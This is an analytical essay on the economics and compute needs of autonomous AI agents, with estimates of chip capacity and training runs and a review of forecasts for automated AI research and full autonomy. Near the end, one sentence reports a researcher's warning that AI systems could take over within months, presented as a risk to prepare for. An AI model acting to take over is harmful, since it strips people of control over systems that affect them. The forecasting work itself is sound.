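Checking an agent's work can cost more than the computing. If a person paid $120 an hour spends a tenth of the task's length checking each attempt, this adds $12 to the agent's $10 for each hour of task length. The limit then falls from 97 hours to 66, or to 49 if checking takes a fifth of the task's length. Even if computing were free, checks at a tenth of the task's length would keep the limit from exceeding 90 hours without a longer horizon. Programming suits agents partly because tests can do much of the checking automatically.

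Repeated attempts do not always help, because agents often fail the same task every time. An agent that has failed once may therefore go on spending money with no chance of success. Bai and colleagues found that agents typically used more tokens on bugs that every model failed to fix than on bugs that every model fixed. For Kimi K2, the difference was about 2 million tokens.

A more cautious owner would let the agent try once and pay a person if it failed. For a 27-hour task, that costs $270 for the attempt plus a 50% chance of paying $3,240, an average of $1,890. This is 42% cheaper than hiring the person at the start. The policy saves money whenever the agent's chance of success is above c ÷ h, which is one in 12 here. Under Ord's rule, the chance falls to one in 12 for a 97-hour task, the same limit as before. So the limit doesn't depend on retries being independent, although the cost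 of a long task does.

With the same horizon, the limit rises to about 167 hours if the success rate follows a Weibull curve with k = 0.7, and to 297 hours if it follows a logistic curve. Little data supports either curve for tasks this long, so these figures are weak evidence that month-long tasks are already economical.

The choice of horizon makes a bigger difference. Using the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's internal results instead of METR's 27 lowers the limit from 97 hours to 8. At $50 an hour, the limit is less than 3 hours. It would be higher for an OpenAI researcher, who costs far more than $120 an hour, so the figure of 97 hours means little unless it is tied to a particular workplace.

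Failures can also do damage. For the 27-hour task, the agent stops being cheaper than the person if the average failure costs the owner more than $2,700 on top of the wasted attempt. A bad advertisement draft may cost nothing extra, but a wrong tax return could easily cost more than that.

The shop in the test for full autonomy had $1,500 a month to spend on its agent. At $10 an hour, 167 hours of work would cost $1,670 before any retries, so the owner would have to make up the difference and the agent would fail the fifth condition. If the price fell 13-fold, the same work would cost about $130. But Emberson and Roodman's rate applies to abilities that some model already has, and no model can yet run the shop for a year.

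## Counting how many agents the world's chips can run and what training takes

One agent uses only a fraction of a chip's arithmetic capacity, according to the figures in the previous section. In October 2025, Epoch AI did the same calculation for OpenAI and estimated that the company had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers". Each represents the amount of work a person does in an eight-hour day, on tasks that AI can already do, and none would pass the test for full autonomy.

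### Seven million digital workers

The estimate comes from one division:

digital workers = tokens a company's models process in a day ÷ tokens that match one person's working day

Epoch AI estimated the first number in two ways. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and about 44% of them, or 480,000, ran finished models. At peak 8-bit speed, those chips could perform 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day. Assuming 5 to 30% utilisation, Epoch AI reduced that to roughly 10^25 FLOP a day. It guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and so needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

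The other method estimates OpenAI's daily token count from the number of messages. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for companies that use the models through their own software gives 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion. Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, so the OpenAI figure is at least plausible.

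A person's working day is harder to convert into tokens. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But a token of human thought may not do as much work as a token from GPT-5. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

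Combining the two conversions gives the median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, so the estimate is useful mainly for its order of magnitude.

### Why dividing by the brain gives far fewer

Other researchers have divided a stock of computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in 24 hours, so OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would match only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 70 times larger.

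Some of the gap comes from counting hours differently. The brain calculation assumes 24 hours of thinking a day, while a digital worker does eight hours of work. With eight hours for both, the chips match about 350,000 brains, and the gap shrinks to 20-fold.

The rest arises because models do these particular tasks with less arithmetic than a brain. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP in eight hours. GPT-5 would need between 8 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^18 FLOP for a day's worth of METR's tasks, which is 6 to 360 times less. The brain's total also includes what a programmer uses for seeing, balancing, hearing and remembering past work.

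The token method is therefore the better guide to work that agents already do. The brain figure could be more accurate for a fully autonomous agent, which might need some of those other abilities, but it is very uncertain. Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would put the number of agents anywhere from about 1,000 to 12 million.

### The estimate with 2026 figures

OpenAI had far more chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents. About half of OpenAI's computing that year went to running models for users, which equals about 870,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the October estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, projected that OpenAI's capacity would grow about fourfold during 2026. If it did, and the same share still goes to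 running models for users, that work now uses about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, 7.3 times the October estimate.

If nothing else had changed, the 7 million digital workers would become 51 million, and the 19 trillion tokens a day would become about 140 trillion. But newer chips are better at running agents, so they produce more tokens per H100-equivalent, and agents now use more tokens per job. If each hour of human work takes a million new tokens, as assumed in the previous section, 140 trillion tokens a day would support about 17 million digital workers.

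The choice of tokens per working day matters much more than the number of chips:

| Assumption in the October 2025 estimate | Range | Effect on the number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total H100-equivalents | 0.8 to 1.4 million | 1.8-fold |
| FLOP per token | 100 to 600 billion | 6-fold |
| Utilisation | 5 to 30% | 6-fold |
| Tokens that match a person's working day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33-fold |

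The message count helps check the middle two, because it doesn't depend on the size of the model or the speed of the chips. There is no similar check for the last one. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many tokens its agents use on jobs that take people a known amount of time, including jobs the agents fail.

### How many chips there are

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if delivery and installation take three months, or 12 million if they take six. OpenAI used between 10 and 15% of the world's working capacity. The five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half, since much of the rest was used to recommend videos, choose advertisements or run smaller companies' models.

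The computing capacity of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Shipments of Google's chips are growing faster for now. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

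Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its 8-bit computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for most of the difference. Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

Developers concentrate many of these chips in a few very large data centres. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity on one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. By mid-2026 the record holder was a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI puts it at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs. By November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest. In its September ranking of data centres by power, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts for computing equipment, excluding cooling.

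The October estimate is about 15 digital workers per H100-equivalent. The previous section's figures for GLM-5.3 lead to a similar number. If each agent used 16% of an H100, six would fit on a chip, and six agents working around the clock do as much as 18 people working eight-hour days. At 15 per chip, the New Carlisle site could run about 10 million digital workers, using roughly 110 watts each. A human brain uses 20 watts, day and night.

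### How the AI 2027 forecast has done

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast the chips that the scenario's automated AI research would need. It predicted that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean calculated this rate by multiplying a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold yearly increase in the chip area that factories produce. He expected production to be limited mainly by the supply of fast memory and of the packaging that joins memory to processors.

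| | Dean's forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, perhaps 16 million running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 52 million sold and 41 million running, if 2.6-fold growth continued |
| Power for AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | More than 10 gigawatts |
| Leading company's average stock, 2025 | 1 million | OpenAI grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million during the year |
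| Leading company's spending on computing, 2026 | $30 to 40 billion | OpenAI planned about $50 billion |
| Largest training run finished by early 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Largest known run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The chip forecast has been very accurate, but the power forecast is harder to check. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives only a lower limit of 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the power for the world's AI at "tens of gigawatts", which is consistent with Dean's forecast of 29 gigawatts for the end of the year, but also with many other forecasts.

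Chips have cost more than Dean expected. He forecast that spending on AI data centres would be $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI expected the annual rate to approach $1 trillion during 2026. Epoch AI also reported that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, while in Dean's model the cost of owning one was falling.

Dean's largest error was about training. He assumed that the leading company would use about 40% of its computing for training runs and only about 5% for research experiments. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and other developers show the same pattern. Developers had about as many chips as Dean predicted but used them differently. Secrecy could also explain some of the gap between the training runs he predicted and those disclosed,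 since a company may have finished a larger run without disclosing it.

### What training takes

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, but still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

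*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the limit covers reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows exceptions, and suspects that the Fable and Mythos models, and probably Opus 5.5, exceeded the limit. Nesov has also lowered an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series.

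The largest publicly known training run was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, runs would have exceeded 2 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. Anthropic reached or advanced the frontier with models that took less than a twentieth of that.

Runs of this size are small compared with the computing power now available. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If they could all work on one job, they would finish 10^26 FLOP in 40 hours and repeat Grok 4's training in about eight days. In practice, the chips are spread over many sites and most are busy with other work. But a developer that wanted a training run ten times larger than that of any 2026 Claude model could evidently find the hardware.

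Anthropic's disclosure also matters for regulation, because some laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that this threshold excludes capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

### How better algorithms shrink a training run

Algorithmic efficiency is the ability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that it improves about sixfold a year. If g is the yearly improvement, the computation needed for a fixed ability after n years is

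FLOP needed = original FLOP ÷ g^n

Grok 4 is a convenient starting point. The table also shows a threefold improvement (the rate used in the review of Cotra's forecast) and how long training would take on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation after a sixfold improvement.

| Years after Grok 4 | FLOP needed, threefold gains | FLOP needed, sixfold gains | Time on 100,000 H100s, sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
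| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 145 days |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 8.3 × 10^25 | 24 days |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4 days |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 16 hours |

With sixfold gains, the requirement falls below 10^26 FLOP after about 11 months, and with threefold gains after about 18. The higher rate makes it easier to explain how Claude models using less than 10^26 FLOP were ahead of Grok 4 in 2026, though Anthropic may also be more efficient than xAI. McCandlish believes Anthropic is more efficient than its competitors in general.

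The lower rows are probably too optimistic. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a design makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. A developer that uses better algorithms to shrink a run therefore loses part of the benefit as the run gets smaller. Davidson expects the effect to be modest over the few months between measurements, but it could add up over several years.

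The formula also cannot be used for an agent that runs a shop for a year, because nobody has trained one and the original FLOP is unknown.

### Whether chips, power or ideas are the limit

Neither chips nor power would prevent someone from running a single autonomous agent. An agent that worked without pause would do as much as three digital workers and use about a fifth of an H100-equivalent within a larger installation. If full autonomy took 100 times as much computation as today's tasks, because the agent checked everything repeatedly and thought for longer before each decision, the agent would need 20 chips. At 1,000 times as much, it would need 200, which many universities could afford.

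The evidence also suggests that there is enough computing power for training, though this is less certain. In the previous section's example, a working year with GLM-5.3 took 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Learning from that year's tokens takes a further three times as much, or about 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP. A simulated year of shopkeeping therefore takes 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP in total, and 10^26 FLOP is enough for about 150,000 such years. Developers still lack a realistic simulator and a reliable score for good judgement.

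This conclusion would be wrong if full autonomy needs roughly as much training compute as Cotra estimated. The lowest of her neural-network anchors has a median of 10^32 FLOP, which would take 41 million H100-equivalents nearly 200 years at 40% utilisation. Chips would then be the limit unless algorithms improved enormously. Models have gained many abilities with a millionth of that compute, which is a reason to doubt the anchor but doesn't refute it for the abilities they still lack.

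Finding the missing ideas also takes chips, because researchers have to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI agents multiplied a company's research labour by ten, progress would speed up 3.5-fold with the same chips and tenfold with ten times as many. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the extra chips the company had reason to buy. The exponents for labour and chips are assumptions, so the exact share means little, but the general point is sound that a shortage of ideas is partly a shortage of computing for experiments.

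The number of chips needed to run millions of agents depends on how much computing power each agent uses. A million agents working around the clock, each using as much as today's agents, would need about 200,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the New Carlisle site's capacity. If each used 100 times as much, they would need 20 million, about half of all the AI chips now running. A hundred million agents using as much as today's would draw about 11 gigawatts, roughly the minimum The Decoder gave for all the world's AI chips in January.

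Those chips are already in use. Research that Mantell and Stewart summarised in June found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, and Epoch AI expects a shortage soon, particularly for agents with long histories. According to Epoch AI, the value of coding agents' work among OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month. The world's capacity to run agents grew more slowly, doubling about every five and a half months in the year to mid-2026.

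The largest developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a bigger share of the chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple their own each year while the total triples, which gives them about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity, and continuing to quadruple would mean more than doubling a budget of about $1 trillion every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI was already speeding up the whole economy dramatically. A large population of autonomous agents might therefore have to earn the money for its own expansion, which is the test's fifth condition applied to millions of agents.

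## Forecasting when full autonomy might arrive

Few published forecasts give a date for full autonomy. Most are about AI that can automate AI research, because it could soon lead to AI with most other abilities.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), forecasts two such milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good at research that a company forced to choose between its AI researchers and the best human ones would keep the AIs. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, would be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this timeline somewhat less likely than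 not.

Other forecasters use different milestones. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a date for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, according to the investor news feed Futu. OpenAI has a target date for an automated AI researcher. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) estimates when AI will do almost all AI research and development. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

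| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Method | Conditions for full autonomy it could leave unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Several models and judgement | Paying for its upkeep, and knowing its limits outside research |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 | Several models and judgement | Paying for its upkeep, if its owner doesn't let it earn |
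| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Judgement | Same as for Lifland and colleagues |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target | Paying for its upkeep, and choosing its own projects |
| Clark | Recursive self-improvement | 60% by the end of 2028 | Judgement | Paying for its upkeep |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Judgement | Probably none |
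| METR | More than 99% of AI research automated | Median of late 2032 | Model with eight parameters | A year without rescue, since people could still do the last 1% |
| Karpathy | Human-level AI | About 2035 | Judgement | Probably none |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 | Survey | Probably none |

An AI could reach some of these milestones without being fully autonomous. When an AI does research inside a company, the company pays for its chips, engineers repair the data centre, and many copies of the AI can rerun a failed experiment. It could do better research than any human without ever earning enough to pay for its electricity. A shopkeeper has to be dependable all year but doesn't need exceptional talent, so a dependable agent with ordinary abilities could pass the test for full autonomy before anyone builds a superhuman AI researcher.

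### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest way to get a date is to extend METR's trend until the time horizon reaches a year of work:

doublings needed = log₂(horizon needed ÷ present horizon)

A working year is about 2,000 hours, and reaching that from a 27-hour horizon takes about 6.2 doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, it will reach 2,000 hours in about 22 months, in late 2028. At the original study's rate of one doubling every seven months, it will take until mid-2030.

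That agent would still fail half of its year-long tasks. If the failure rate is constant, as Ord's rule assumes, an agent needs a 50% horizon of 138,000 hours to succeed at 99% of 2,000-hour tasks, and that horizon is 12.3 doublings away. The table also treats the shop's year as 250 separate eight-hour jobs, and failing one job in 100 would close the shop.

| What the agent must do | 50% horizon needed | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
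|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 2,000-hour task with 50% success | 2,000 hours | 6.2 | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| One 2,000-hour task with 90% success | 13,000 hours | 8.9 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |
| One 2,000-hour task with 99% success | 138,000 hours | 12.3 | Mid-2030 | Early 2034 |
| 250 eight-hour jobs, with a 90% chance of keeping the shop open | 130 hours | 2.3 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |

At the faster rate, an agent would reach a 90% chance of success in mid-2029 if the year is treated as one long task, or two years earlier if it is treated as many separate tasks. A real shop is somewhere in between, because most of its jobs are separate but a few early decisions, such as the lease, affect everything that follows.

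The table uses the same doubling time at every level of reliability. METR expects this to be roughly right, because the trends at 50% and 80% success have been very similar. But in OpenAI's internal results, by the rough calculation made earlier, the agents' 80% horizon barely changed between March and October while their 50% horizon more than doubled. If reliability is improving that slowly, the table's dates for 90% and 99% success are much too early.

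The forecast date also depends on the starting point. The same calculation gave OpenAI's agents a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours on real work, doubling every five months. A 2,000-hour horizon is almost ten doublings from there, so it would arrive in late 2030 instead of late 2028. Errors in METR's timings of human work have a smaller effect. ErnestScribbler found that they change the doubling time by less than 10%, which would move the late-2028 date by about two months.

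An earlier essay, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, assumed that the length of software tasks AI can complete would keep doubling every four months. It projected month-long (167-hour) tasks by the end of 2027, though its author jokingly called the exercise irresponsible. On METR's newest figures, AI would reach that length in about September 2027. The trend has held up well, but it covers little of the judgement needed to run a shop.

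### Why the trend might bend

The dates above assume that every doubling takes equally long. Suppose instead that each one takes r times as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes d months, then n doublings take

total time = d × (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r)

Even a small change in pace matters over many doublings:

| Starting from 3.6 months | 2,000-hour horizon | 138,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
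| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last (r = 0.9) | Spring 2028 | Early 2029 |
| No change | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Each doubling 10% longer than the last (r = 1.1) | Spring 2029 | Mid-2033 |

When r is 0.9, the total never exceeds 36 months, however many doublings there are. The formula then gives an infinite horizon by late 2029, which is a good reason not to extrapolate very far with it.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that progress will slow. Developers used to spend only a small part of their training computation on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part quickly without greatly increasing the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share, it can grow only as fast as total training computation. The essay predicts that the doubling time will return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI also attributes the recent acceleration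 to reasoning models, which is consistent with a temporary boost. But METR's November figures don't yet show a slowdown.

Progress could also speed up if AI helps researchers build better AI. The same essay predicted that AI would double the pace of companies' research only when models had horizons of about six months. METR has since estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress has already doubled, while the best public models have a 27-hour horizon. If that estimate is right and AI is the main cause, the doubling came at a much shorter horizon than the essay predicted.

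### METR's evidence from Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, training computation and the use of AI.

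Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the public evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4.

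The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no change in the rate before or after it. That reading is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, to keep it from competitors. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for it.

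Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the company's August report with a private one. Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Its private estimate was slightly under twofold, which the company considered more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

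METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. Anthropic's progress is therefore evidence that agents can be very useful, but not that they are fully autonomous.

### What a doubling implies for researchers

Doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic assessment.

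Progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the contribution from computation stays the same, doubling the total to four takes three units from algorithms, so algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds of the total, they must improve 2.5 times as fast to double it. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

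Tadepalli's model assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter roughly equally. If they matter exactly equally, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2 to 3 without more computing power requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates that about 10 times as much labour is needed, meaning that each researcher would experience ten working days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

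Neither figure is very reliable, although the two agree surprisingly well. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at estimating such things. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on its starting point. If progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the same steps give a labour speed-up of about 3, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli attributes more of the acceleration to extra chips, which would lower the figure further.

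Other measures suggest a large speed-up but don't establish its size. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's *Notes* summarises Thomas Kwa's argument that an eightfold increase in code implies at least a doubling of each researcher's productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

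A controlled experiment would be more convincing, but it has become hard to run. METR's early trials compared how long developers took with and without AI, and found that early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down. Newer models seem to speed them up, but METR now considers the method unreliable because some developers refuse to take part or hold back tasks they expect AI to speed up. Many also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task is no longer a good measure of how much they get done.

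### Google's conflicting evidence

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and investment.

On 29 November, The News International published remarks by Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, who called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google's recent gains. That could be true even if the index is rising no faster than before. Suppose human researchers used to raise the index by 10 points a year and now manage only 7 because the easy ideas are gone. If AI adds the other 3, it is a major factor in the gains, but the index still rises by 10 points a year.

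Google's report is better evidence about the speed of progress than the interview, because it relies on a measured index. It shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without doubling its rate of progress. This doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, which may be using its agents better. But the evidence doesn't establish that the whole industry has sped up as much as Anthropic, so the figure of 1.4 for all developers is a safer estimate.

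### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within a week of METR's report. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Simple arithmetic gives the same result, since 80% of a 0.9 increase is about 0.7. In August, even the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The new estimate also puts the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure.

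The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
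| Extend the growing speed-up from each additional point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simplified model, assuming that better software alone can drive runaway progress | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in the project's main model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The last method gives a later date if it also requires a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because simulations that match both figures tend to grow more slowly.

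Most of these results fall in 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, including staff reports and the company's automation chart. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, more than one of the estimates will be too early.

The February 2027 result has another weakness. It treats the 1.7-fold speed-up as a fact, although METR's own range is wide and the model considered such a speed-up very unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a true speed-up that large was 4% before the report. Suppose also that METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that it is real is then

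0.04 × 0.8 ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

The real chance is probably much higher, because there is other evidence for a speed-up and the model may have started with too low a probability. The calculation just shows why a forecast should move only part of the way towards a surprising measurement. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of what went wrong with the model highly preliminary.

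Their published forecast is more cautious than the February date, putting the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Mowshowitz agrees that timelines have become shorter but worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 when it is only a possibility. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. His view seems better supported by the evidence than a firm expectation of 2027, because so much depends on one company's partly secret data.

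A correct forecast of when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive would not give a date for full autonomy. Such an AI would make an early date more likely, since it could work on whatever invention is still missing. But it would still need a way to test whether an agent's judgement holds up over a year, and testing this by having an agent run a shop would take a full year unless the AI could build a realistic simulation.

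### Company targets and longer forecasts

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal rather than a forecast, and companies have commercial reasons to announce ambitious goals. However, OpenAI said in September that it had reached its previous goal, an "automated research intern", though it decided for itself what counted as success.

Kwa's model for METR, published in February, gives a median of late 2032 for the automation of more than 99% of AI research and development. Kwa simplified the AI Futures Project's model and chose conservative assumptions. Even so, most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa suspects that existing trends could lead to extremely powerful AI without the fully automated coding and superhuman research taste that drive the AI Futures Project's forecast. The model came out nine months before METR's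 assessment of Anthropic, so its median date may now be too late.

Respondents to Grace's 2023 survey gave much later dates. Their combined answers put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Asked separately when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that the respondents did not have a settled view. Forecasts were also changing quickly, since the date in a similar survey a year earlier was 2060 instead of 2047. The 2023 survey took place before most of today's agents existed, and it is better evidence of how uncertain AI researchers were then than of when full autonomy will arrive.

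Karpathy's estimate of a decade, made in October 2025, has held up better in one respect. It rested on specific weaknesses, such as the lack of continual learning, and some of them remain. At the other extreme, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, said in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz. Christiano was describing a risk to prepare for, though, while Karpathy was describing what he expected to happen.

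### How past forecasts have done

Forecasts that extend a measured trend have done fairly well over short periods. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she considered her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, although METR measured it on a newer set of tasks.

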